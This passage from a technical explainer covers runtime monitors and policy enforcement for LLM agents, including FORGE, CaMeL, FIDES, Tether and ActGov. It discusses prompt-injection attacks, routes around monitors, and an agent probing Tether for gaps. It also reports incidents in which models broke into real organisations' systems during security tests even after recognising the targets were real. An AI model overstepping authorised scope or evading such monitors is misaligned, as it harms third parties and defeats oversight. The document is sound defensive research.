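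A rule can fail if it counts the wrong event. In an example that InfoQ reports, a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the policy adds up results, it allows all three because there are no results yet, but if it adds up requests, it denies the third. The single-use approval has the same weakness. It counts a transfer only after it succeeds, so two refunds sent together could both rely on one approval.

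On Amazon's gateway, Dogwood's history covers only one session. The calling program chooses the session's identifier, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. If the refund agent's harness opened a session for each complaint, each complaint would have its own €1,000 allowance. The shop could use one session for the whole day, but then an order that one agent had read would count as read by all of them, unless the rule also compared the agents' identities. No condition can look back more than 24 hours, so a Chinese Wall in Dogwood would lapse after a day.

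Some tools, unlike Cedar's, can analyse rules about history. *Tether* gives computer-checked proofs, covering runs of any length, that the policy in its tests has seven properties, such as that secret data never enters the agent's context.

Interest in such rules is growing. Zorz (2026) reports in *Strands Box* that AWS has also released a sandbox of the same name, which checks an agent's earlier actions before it runs a command. Raman (2026) writes in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for its own sandbox, OpenShell, partly because Cedar offers a path to rules about history.

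Existing tests often lack the data needed to check rules about history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined three collections of agent runs and found that they record enough to show whether an attack succeeded, but often omit approvals, times and where data came from. The researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits.

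## Rules about where data came from

Suppose the refund agent asks to send a customer an email that reads "The number you asked for is 4417". In one run, the model copied 4417 from the delivery record, where it is the code for a parcel locker. In another, it copied the same digits from the payment record, where they are the end of a card number. The two tool calls are identical, but Rule 2 forbids the second, because the shop may not email anything derived from card data to outsiders. If the agent opened both records before writing the email, the history of earlier calls is the same too. To enforce Rule 2, a monitor therefore needs the email's provenance, the record of which earlier inputs influenced it.

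### Labels and how they combine

The usual approach is information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it along to everything computed from that data. Denning set out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Besides the labels, it has two parts:

- **An ordering.** A → B means that data with label A may flow to a place with label B.
- **A combining rule.** A ⊕ B is the label for anything computed from data with labels A and B.

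In the simplest case, the labels are "public" and "secret". Public data may flow into a secret file but not the reverse, and anything computed from both is secret. Labels can also be sets. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on the first two is labeled {medical, financial} and may go only into files whose label includes both.

The combined label has to be the lowest one that both inputs may flow to. A lower label would let a program strip a secret of its label by mixing it with something harmless, and a higher one would restrict more than necessary. Denning shows that a finite set of labels with such a combining rule and a lowest label forms what mathematicians call a lattice. The ordering is also transitive, so a monitor can check one step at a time. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C.

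Trustworthiness works the same way, except that the concern is what an input may have corrupted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use both kinds of label:

| | Secrecy | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted flow | public → secret | trusted → untrusted |
| Combining two levels | secret if either input is secret | untrusted if either input is untrusted |
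| Labels as sets of people | permitted readers; keep only those on both lists | possible writers; keep everyone on either list |

For example, suppose Ines, Omar and the customer may read an order, but only Ines and Omar may read a note about suspected fraud. Then only Ines and Omar may read a text derived from both.

### Why a monitor cannot test for leaks exactly

Ideally, outsiders would observe the same behaviour whatever the secrets were, a requirement called non-interference. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, point out that no single run can satisfy or violate it, because it concerns how possible runs relate to one another. Suppose the agent emails a customer that cards sometimes expire before a refund arrives. The email reveals that the customer's card has expired if only customers with expired cards get it, but reveals nothing if every customer does. The email is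 the same in both cases, and a monitor that watches one run cannot observe what the agent would have done with a different card.

Clarkson and Schneider give an even simpler example. One system unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies their rule that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A second system always outputs the secret bit, which violates the rule. But every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so no method that judges runs one by one can accept the first system and reject the second.

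Labels are a cautious substitute, because they treat every input that could have influenced an email as if it had. A monitor that uses them will block the locker code if the agent has also read the payment record. Labels can also miss leaks, because a program can reveal information by not acting. If the agent emails only customers with expired cards, a customer who hears nothing can infer that their card is valid, and there is no email to label. Costa and colleagues accept this gap. Their system tracks data that the agent passes on, but not what an outsider can infer from its choice of calls. Closing the gap would require forbidding almost every outgoing call after the agent had read anything secret.

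### FORGE's event graph

FORGE, the monitor presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records provenance as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event, and an arrow leads from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. The arrows come from three sources:

1. Whatever an agent or program does first may influence what it does later.
2. A message may influence everything its recipient does after receiving it.
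3. A tool call influences its result, which may influence whatever uses it.

If a chain of arrows leads from one event to another, the first "happens before" the second. Two events with no chain between them are concurrent, even if a log lists one above the other. When a model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's input, because FORGE cannot determine which ones the model used.

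FORGE's rules are in Datalog, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Rule 2 takes three lines, and a fourth permits emails in general:

```
CardData(e) :- PaymentRecord(e).
CardData(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), CardData(f).
Allow(a)    :- SendEmail(a).
Deny(a)     :- SendEmail(a), ExternalRecipient(a), CardData(a).
```

The second line is recursive, because it uses `CardData` to define `CardData`. It therefore covers chains of any length, including chains that pass through several agents. Suppose the shop splits the work, so that the refund agent writes notes and a separate mailing agent turns them into emails. FORGE records three events:

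- `e1`: a tool returns the payment record for order 5512.
- `e2`: the refund agent, which has read the record, sends the mailing agent a note.
- `e3`: the mailing agent requests an email to the customer.

The facts are `PaymentRecord(e1)`, `DependsOn(e2, e1)`, `DependsOn(e3, e2)`, `SendEmail(e3)` and `ExternalRecipient(e3)`. The verdict follows in five steps:

| Step | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
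| 1 | `CardData(e1)` | line 1: `e1` is a payment record |
| 2 | `CardData(e2)` | line 2: `e2` depends on `e1` |
| 3 | `CardData(e3)` | line 2: `e3` depends on `e2` |
| 4 | `Allow(e3)` | line 3: `e3` is an email |
| 5 | `Deny(e3)` | line 4: `e3` is an email to an outsider and carries card data |

As in Cedar, denial overrides permission, so FORGE blocks the email. (If neither `Allow` nor `Deny` followed, FORGE would apply the shop's chosen default.) If `e1` were the delivery record instead, step 1 would fail, and so would steps 2, 3 and 5. Only `Allow(e3)` would remain, and the email would go out.

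Now suppose the refund agent opens the payment record just after sending the note. In a log, this read would appear before the email, but no chain of arrows connects them, so FORGE allows the email. A rule that banned all emails after anyone read a payment record would block this email unnecessarily.

### What the guarantee rests on

FORGE guarantees that no action the rules deny will take place, as long as two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. The second is faithful observation, which requires the recorded facts to correctly describe what happened and what depended on what.

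The second condition is hard to meet because Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If the refund agent left its note in a shared file that FORGE did not record, the arrow from `e1` to `e2` would be missing and the card number would go out. FORGE was also tried on OpenClaw, a personal agent that carries the same risk because its conversations with different people share one memory.

The researchers describe superfluous arrows as cautious, which is true for prohibitions like Rule 2, where such arrows can cause only needless refusals. But if a rule allows an action because it depends on an approval, a superfluous arrow could link the action to someone else's approval and wrongly permit it.

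### FORGE's results

The researchers tested FORGE with GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks from AgentDojo, five times each. They compared FORGE's own policy with one from FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues. The FIDES policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its input. FORGE's policy checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. In every test, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

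| Additional defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Offering only the tools the task needs | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

In most of the 0.9%, FORGE had blocked the harmful calls. The rest involved the text of the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check. The agent completed almost twice as many tasks under FORGE's own policy as under FIDES's policy, with similar security. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because the test used AgentDojo's standard agent, which lacks FIDES's method of hiding untrusted text.

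FORGE helped agents finish more customer service tasks. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, four times per task. Average completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The gain came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked something, where completion rose by 31.1 percentage points for the airline and 8.3 for the shop. LeanGuard had slightly lowered completion on the same benchmark, but with much smaller models, which may be worse at recovering from a refusal.

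The third study used MALADE, a team of agents that searches official US drug labels for links between medicines and health problems. Each agent that consults the labels needs a supervisor's approval, and an approval from an earlier session does not count. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. With FORGE, the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59, because agents had to ask for approval after a refusal and then try again. The check itself took a median of under a millisecond in the τ²-bench tests.

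### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

FORGE leaves the agent as it is and checks what it does. Two designs from 2025 change the agent, so that the model making the decisions does not have to read untrusted text. One of them is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues describe in *CaMeLoT* (2026):

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python.
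2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model never receives the results.
3. Where the plan needs someone to interpret a text, the interpreter gives that text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. Every value carries tags for its sources and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy.

In one example, the plan is to read the messages in a channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address, and send Bob a message. Someone who plants text in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, but can cause the quarantined model to return a different address. The tags let a policy refuse any recipient address that came from an untrusted source.

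Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's performance comparable, while *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo for CaMeL and FIDES. Both can be right because the loss depends heavily on the task, and CaMeL is weakest on travel tasks.

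### FIDES: labels in the agent loop

FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model decides on each step after seeing the last result. It also tracks one label for the model's entire input. If a tool returns data that would raise this label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it raises the input's label and restricts what the agent may do afterwards. Unlike a CaMeL agent, a FIDES agent can therefore change its plan in response to what it reads.

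Two policies do most of the work. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, requires a trusted input, and data may go only to people who are all permitted to read it. With these policies, no genuine attack in AgentDojo succeeded. Costa and colleagues measured the cost with GPT-4o, as the share of tasks completed without attacks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
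| No policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovers part of the loss in every group of tasks except travel. Most travel tools were harmless enough to use with untrusted input, and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures are intended. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

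### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, mostly from the same Microsoft group, argue that such comparisons are misleading. An agent without labels needs a person to confirm every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs one only when a policy check fails. They counted the tasks that agents completed without any human approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, their new agent that considers the policies when it plans, completed 59.1%. This is a fair measure for a shop that would otherwise have staff confirm everything, but it assumes that those staff would stop every injected action. Anthropic's study of Claude Code testers makes that doubtful, which if anything strengthens the case for asking people less often.

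CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking its complete plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a state machine and tests it against rules about order, such as requiring a security team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives the path that broke it and can repair the plan. Unlike a monitor that can only stop a run, CaMeLoT can also check liveness properties, such as whether every path through the plan eventually closes every open ticket.

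*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) covers agents that remember earlier requests. Suppose that on Monday an agent stores an invoice in which an attacker has planted a bank account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows the planning model only a description, so the account number is still untrusted on Tuesday. Attack success fell to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. But when there were no attacks, the agent completed only 29.0% of AgentDojo tasks with the label checks switched on, compared with 53.0% when they were off. On the linked requests, it completed 35.3% instead of 62.5%. The main reason is that many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on outside information.

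### When everything becomes secret

These losses point to the main objection to labels, which security researchers call label creep. A language model mixes its whole input, so once it has read a secret, everything it writes afterwards may depend on that secret. If the refund agent handled a day's complaints in one conversation and opened a payment record at nine o'clock, FORGE would block every later email to a customer, even one that said only "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday".

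Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far better system design can limit the spread of labels. Their simulated agents had no language models and passed labels along as they worked through random tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Routing everything through a central coordinator spread labels further than letting agents communicate directly, by about 5 percentage points of all calls when four of 20 were sensitive. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents. But 20 agents that can all talk to one another have 190 connections to monitor, compared with 10 for five agents. Labels still spread in even the best arrangement, partly because nothing in the simulation could remove them, but the result does show that splitting up the work is not enough to stop the spread.

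**Isolated models.** One response is to have a separate model read the sensitive text, as CaMeL and FIDES do. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper serves a similar purpose. Newer designs make isolation more flexible. *APPA* (2026) opens an isolated branch of an ordinary agent only when needed, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the isolated agent use tools as far as its labels permit. Isolation works well if the next step is the same whatever the text contains, as when a user wants three emails summarized and the summary sent to a colleague. It works less well for the refund agent, whose decision depends on the complaint. Deceptive text can still make the isolated model write a false summary, and a summary of a payment record needs the same secrecy as the record itself.

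**Typed extraction.** The isolated model can instead return an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. FIDES's design records the type in the label, so that a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted complaint but refuse free text. One bit is too little to contain an injected instruction. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) warns that an agent that keeps asking about the same hidden value can eventually learn all of it. A 16-digit card number takes at most 54 yes-or-no questions, so the system has to limit how many the agent can ask. A single answer can also do harm. If the question is whether the parcel arrived, a dishonest customer can get €120 with one false "no". Costa and colleagues left fixed types out of their AgentDojo tests, so FIDES's results provide no evidence on how well fixed types work.

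**Explicit exceptions.** Declassification removes a secrecy label from chosen data, and endorsement marks chosen untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends both as controlled exceptions. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a to-do list once rather than approve each of its ten tasks. It offers no declassification because Kolluri and colleagues think the decision to release a secret depends too much on the situation. In Agent libOS, each release is valid only once, for one agent, one recipient and one exact text. Zhang notes that the system cannot control what the recipient does with the text afterward. The shop could also write a small program that takes a payment record and returns only the last four digits, without the secrecy label. That program would become part of the trusted computing base, and someone would still have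 to decide whether releasing those digits is harmless.

**Estimating influence.** A more ambitious approach is to work out which inputs the model used. One method, which Costa and colleagues describe but don't use, identifies the influential messages and has the model rewrite its answer using only those. The new answer needs only their labels, because the model didn't see the rest when writing it. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates how much each word of the input influenced each word of the output, and a language model then decides whether to allow the action. This could lift the restriction on the locker code when the agent has also read the payment record, but the decision again depends on a model that an attacker may be able to fool.

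For most complaints, the shop can avoid the problem by leaving payment records out of the refund agent's tools, because the payment service can return money to the original card without showing the agent the card number. If a customer asks which card the shop charged, the harness can use the four-digit program to answer in a separate run, and the label lasts only until that run ends.

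## Whether the monitor sees what is really happening

Rule 3 forbids refunds above €50 while the fraud check is down. Suppose a developer has mistakenly set up the harness to get the fraud check's status from a test copy of the service, which always reports that it is running. During a real outage, the agent requests a €120 refund and the policy engine allows it. The rule is correct and the engine applied it correctly, but the status it was given was false.

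A monitor's picture of events can be wrong in three ways:

- **Bypass.** The agent acts by a route that the monitor doesn't cover, so no check takes place.
- **Misleading description.** The monitor checks the action, but the action's effects differ from what the request describes.
- **False declaration.** The monitor has the right action, but a condition that somebody declared, such as "this machine has no internet access", does not hold.

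### Closing the routes around the monitor

FORGE's guarantee, like most others, assumes complete mediation, so whoever deploys the monitor has to make sure that no action can bypass it.

It helps to start from the effects rather than the tools. The shop would list everything that can cause a payment: the refund tool, any script that has the payment service's key, the service's administration page, and any other program that can request payments. It would then close every route from the agent to a payment except the one through the gateway. At PocketOS, a monitor that covered only the agent's declared tools could have missed the deletion, because the agent contacted Railway directly.

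Three measures cover most of this for the refund agent. Only the gateway holds the payment key, so a program that contacts the payment service directly cannot log in. A firewall lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. Every night, a program compares the payment service's list of refunds with the gateway's log. A refund without a matching decision means there is still a way around the gateway, but this check finds it only after the money has been paid.

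A coding agent is harder to confine because its shell can start any program on the machine. Its monitor has to work at the operating-system level, because every program needs the operating system to open a file or a network connection.

### Why a command's text is not enough

The refund tool's name and arguments describe its effect almost completely, but a shell command may reveal very little. The effect of `python tidy.py` depends on the contents of `tidy.py`, which the agent may have just written, and on any other files the script loads. Variables and wildcards get their values only when the command runs. Different commands can also have the same effect, like the `cp` and `cat` commands that Miller and Shapiro compared, so a rule that looks for `cp` misses the `cat` command.

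Conversely, the same text can be harmless at one moment and harmful the next. In an example from *Tether*, a coding agent may upload a status report to GitHub, but not the company's inventory:

| Command | What it does | Report afterwards | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| upload the report | sends public text | public | allow |
| copy the inventory over the report | changes a local file | sensitive | allow |
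| upload the report | sends the inventory | sensitive | deny |

The first and third commands are identical. A monitor can distinguish them only if it has recorded what happened in between.

### A trial run in a disposable copy

Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Google published in November 2026, runs each command before deciding whether to accept the results:

1. Tether starts the command in a temporary layer on top of the real file system. The command can read the real files, but all its changes go into the layer.
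2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network.
3. Outgoing network requests wait at a local proxy. Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops the request.
4. It translates the system calls into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
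5. If the policy allows all these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the layer.

Discarding the layer undoes changes to files, but it can't take back a permitted request that a command sent before doing something forbidden. A trial run would also be useless for the refund tool, because a payment takes effect at the bank, not in the shop's files.

System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether the new text came from the first file. Tether assumes it did and gives the second file the first file's label. A plain copy doesn't go through the model, so it changes the new file's label without raising the label of the agent's input. This reduces the label creep that is a problem in other systems.

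Because the labels stay with the files, one rule against uploading sensitive files works no matter how many times the agent copies them. Amazon's Dogwood keeps a history of events but doesn't label files, so it needs a separate pattern for every sequence of copies. Three ways to copy a file and chains of up to four copies require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and none of them would match a chain of five. A broader Dogwood rule can catch every chain, but it also blocks uploads of unrelated public files.

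### What Tether caught and what it left out

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which coding agents administer computers or work on software. In some runs the agent also had a harmful side task. For comparison, the researchers gave the same runs to Claude Code's auto mode, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added.

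| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | auto mode | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| | auto mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | auto mode | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| | auto mode with Tether's policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Auto mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either set-up. But on LinuxArena, it blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether when given the same policy, and missed only two attacks.

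Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, and seven involved outside servers that nobody had declared for the task. The researchers reasonably regard these 57 refusals as correct. The other 17 came from commands that opened secret files incidentally, such as a search of the whole disk. Even at a low rate, false alarms can far outnumber attacks if attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, the overall rate of 4.7% would mean about 47 false alarms for each attack.

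The 100% applies only to runs in which every action took place in the foreground and Tether could record and interpret it. This excludes database queries, programs that keep running in the background, and harm that depends on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as bad code in a file it is allowed to edit. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content. Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, by banning background programs and databases altogether, but this would also stop legitimate work.

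The results are probably somewhat optimistic even within this scope. The researchers refined the policy over several rounds using runs from the benchmarks, and a recorded agent cannot change its approach after a refusal. In a separate test, a live agent tried to get past Tether on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed gaps in the tracing. Tether's computer-checked proofs could not have revealed those gaps, because they start from the list of actions rather than the system calls.

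The guarantee also depends on the operating system's kernel, the tracing program, the temporary file layer, the proxy, the translation into actions, and the software that runs the policy. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than Anderson thought anyone could analyse completely.

### An environment that differed from its description

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of text hidden on a fictional company's computer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is largely about a false statement in the prompt, where Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding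 between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests, and nobody had checked that the machines were isolated.

The prompt also set no limits on where a model could search, so only isolation could have kept real companies out of the exercise, and it was missing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected runs in three incidents. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

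The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but continued each time, in two runs because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. An internal research model also assumed at first that the systems were part of the exercise, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

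In September, Anthropic corrected parts of this account. The first search had missed some runs, including one in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic also withdrew its explanation that the models had believed what the prompt told them, because a model's stated belief is weak evidence of what drives its actions. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run with clearer signs of a real network, it behaved much as before until the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, each shown only a single result from the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that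 it was a complete replica. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

An agent's own view of its surroundings is a poor source of facts for a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would not have flagged Mythos 5, because they concluded from its written reasoning that it was working in a simulation.

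Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends stating which targets are in scope and writing limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. "You do not have internet access" may be false, and a model that finds a connection may then conclude that it hasn't reached the internet. "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not there is a connection, though, like any rule in a prompt, it still needs a firewall to enforce it.

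OpenAI's incident the same month was different because isolation was in place and its models broke through it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Which facts can be established independently

A shop can check some kinds of fact for itself instead of relying on declarations. Identity is among the easier ones, because a digital signature can show which key approved a statement. When Omar approves a refund, the gateway sends his device the order number, the amount and a random number that it uses only once. The device signs all three with a private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. The agent can't produce this signature because it doesn't have the private key. But the signature doesn't prove that Omar read the complaint, or even that he was the person using the device.

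The fraud-check service could sign its status in the same way. If the test copy had a different key, the harness would have rejected its reports. A signature still wouldn't help if the real service wrongly reported that it was working.

Remote attestation can establish which software a machine has started:

1. As the machine starts, each component computes a fingerprint of the next one before running it. A security chip combines the fingerprints into a single value.
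2. The shop sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the random number and the combined fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The shop checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it tested.

Attestation by a chip in the shop's machine could confirm that the harness is still the one tested in November. It wouldn't show that the harness is free of faults, and the shop has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the model runs on another company's servers, the chip provides no evidence about the model. Attestation might not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because a machine can run exactly the intended software while a router elsewhere connects it to the internet.

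A more direct way to check network access is to try to connect. Before the run, a small program in the agent's environment contacts several outside servers, and if any of them replies, the harness refuses to start the agent. The probe can prove that the network is open but not that it is closed, since another address or type of connection might still work. It has to run on the machines the agent will use. It should also apply a fixed test rather than leave the interpretation to a model, since the research model had the evidence it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion.

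Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify isolation before every security evaluation. The testers should also have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. These checks are unlikely to reveal a gap in isolation that opens later, so testers should also monitor network traffic during the run.

A user's purpose is much harder to establish. Anyone can claim to be testing a company's security with its permission, whether or not that is true. AGENTCAP's tokens contain a field for the agent's declared purpose, but signing the token doesn't make the declaration accurate. It is usually better to base rules on facts that can be checked. The shop can't measure a customer's honesty, but it can check the carrier's delivery record and the customer's earlier refunds. If a rule must depend on purpose, a signed declaration at least records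 who is responsible for the claim.

### When a model supplies the facts

Some facts require someone to interpret a text. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, let a language model supply these facts but not make the decision. Their monitor describes each proposed tool call with a set of records, each of which has a fixed list of possible values. Ordinary code computes most of the records, such as whether the action deletes something. A model directly fills in four kinds:

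- the role of an argument, such as the person who receives a payment;
- where the argument came from;
- whether the task requires checking an account balance;
- how the content of a calendar entry relates to the task.

The model labels the origin of an argument with one of six values, including "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown". Fixed rules then determine whether the call is allowed, refused or sent for approval. Before deployment, an SMT solver searches for any combination of values that would make the rules violate a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the rules need to be repaired.

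The solver can prove that the rules give the right decision for every combination of values, but not that the model chose the right values. If a complaint contains an attacker's account number and the model records it as an account that Ines named, the rule against untrusted payment targets doesn't apply. FORGE would derive the number's origin from recorded events and treat the number cautiously. ActGov can give a more precise answer, but it may be wrong. Five of ActGov's 19 rules depend directly on the role or origin of an argument.

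The design does limit the damage from such mistakes. The model can choose only from the listed values, and a tool outside the task's permissions stays forbidden whatever the model chooses. An attacker who fools the model can therefore misuse only the tools the task allows, though for the refund agent those include payments.

In tests with four models, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against ActGov, while 3.1–6.9% succeeded without a defence. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from 3.6–11.1% to at most 0.7%. When there were no attacks, task completion on AgentDyn stayed the same with one model but fell by 16.7 percentage points with another. The rules also transferred badly from AgentDojo to AgentDyn. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, agents completed only 10% of AgentDyn tasks under rules developed for AgentDojo, compared with 60%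 under rules developed for AgentDyn.

These results provide little evidence about the facts themselves. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model filled in the records correctly. The benchmarks' attacks were written to mislead the agent, not the model that classifies its arguments, and most of these attacks failed even without a defence.

The shop can use such answers more safely if, as in Sapien, they can only add restrictions. For example, if a model judges that a complaint doesn't describe damaged goods, the harness passes the case to Ines. Otherwise, the refund still has to satisfy all five rules.

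## When the context changes during a task

A fact can be true when the monitor checks it and false a few seconds later, when the agent's action takes effect. Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks a file and then opens it, but an attacker swaps the file in between. Agents widen the gap because a model may take minutes to act on a fact it has read, and a person who has to approve the action may take hours.

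In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong were the first to study the problem in language-model agents. They tested three countermeasures on 66 tasks: rewriting the prompt, watching for changes in the data, and merging the check and the action into one tool. Together these cut the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

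### Two refunds that go wrong

Suppose the refund agent requests a €180 refund while the fraud check is running, and the policy engine allows it. Two seconds later the fraud check goes down, and a second after that the harness sends the payment. Rule 3 limits refunds to €50 during an outage, but nobody has confirmed that the fraud check is still running.

In another case, every service works and two agents handle different complaints:

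| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Refunded today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | reads the total and clears €90 | | €900 |
| 10:00:01 | | reads the total and clears €90 | €900 |
| 10:00:02 | pays €90 | | €990 |
| 10:00:03 | | pays €90 | €1,080 |

Either refund alone would have kept the total below €1,000. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) uses nearly the same example and explains why ordinary database protection may miss the conflict. The two payments change different customers' records, so the database does not force them into an order. They conflict only because both change the total that the rule depends on.

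### Locking, reserving and rechecking

The shop has three remedies, and no single one suits both cases.

| Remedy | Fraud check fails before payment | Two €90 refunds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the total from check to payment | no help | B waits, reads €990 and gets a refusal | other refunds have to wait |
| Reserve €90 when the check succeeds | no help | B finds only €10 left | money is tied up for refunds that may never happen |
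| Recheck just before payment | stops the refund, unless the failure comes after the recheck | fails if both agents recheck before either pays | a cleared refund may still fail |

In one of Peng and Wu's experiments, 256 transfers tried to draw on a budget that had room for 50. A program that read the total and passed it to Cedar let about 81 through on average, while every method that tied the check to the payment let through exactly 50. Using a single lock for all transfers is safe but slow. When each transfer took ten milliseconds of work, the single lock allowed 53 transfers a second, compared with 86 when each of 16 budgets had its own lock. While one transfer waited for a person's approval under the single lock, none of 16 unrelated transfers could go ahead.

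Rechecking avoids the wait, but in the same test a competing transfer used up the budget before the person answered, so the approval was useless. A reservation kept the approval valid and let the unrelated transfers proceed. Reservations need an expiry time so that a forgotten request doesn't block the money permanently, but the right time is hard to choose. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested reservations on a desktop computer with bursts of 16 requests for separate targets. Almost none of the requests finished when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, but increasing that to one second let nearly 99% finish.

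Santos-Grueiro also tested rechecks in which one service held the approval and another made the change. A recheck caught every approval that its owner had already withdrawn, but none that the owner withdrew just after the recheck. To close the gap completely, the last check and the change have to happen in one indivisible step. The shop's database can do this for the daily total but not for the fraud check, because the database can't keep another service running and the payment takes place at a bank.

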